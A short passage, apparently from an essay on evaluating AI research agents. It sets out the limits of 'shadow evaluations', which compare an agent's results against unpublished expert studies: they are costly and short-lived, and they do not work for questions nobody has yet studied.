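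Each review took an expert days, and a paper is suitable only until its findings become public. A developer could therefore use shadow evaluations to audit an agent occasionally, but hardly to score the thousands of attempts needed for training. The method also requires that someone has already studied the question in depth. If an agent proposes a treatment for a disease that nobody understands, no researcher has an unpublished answer to compare it with.
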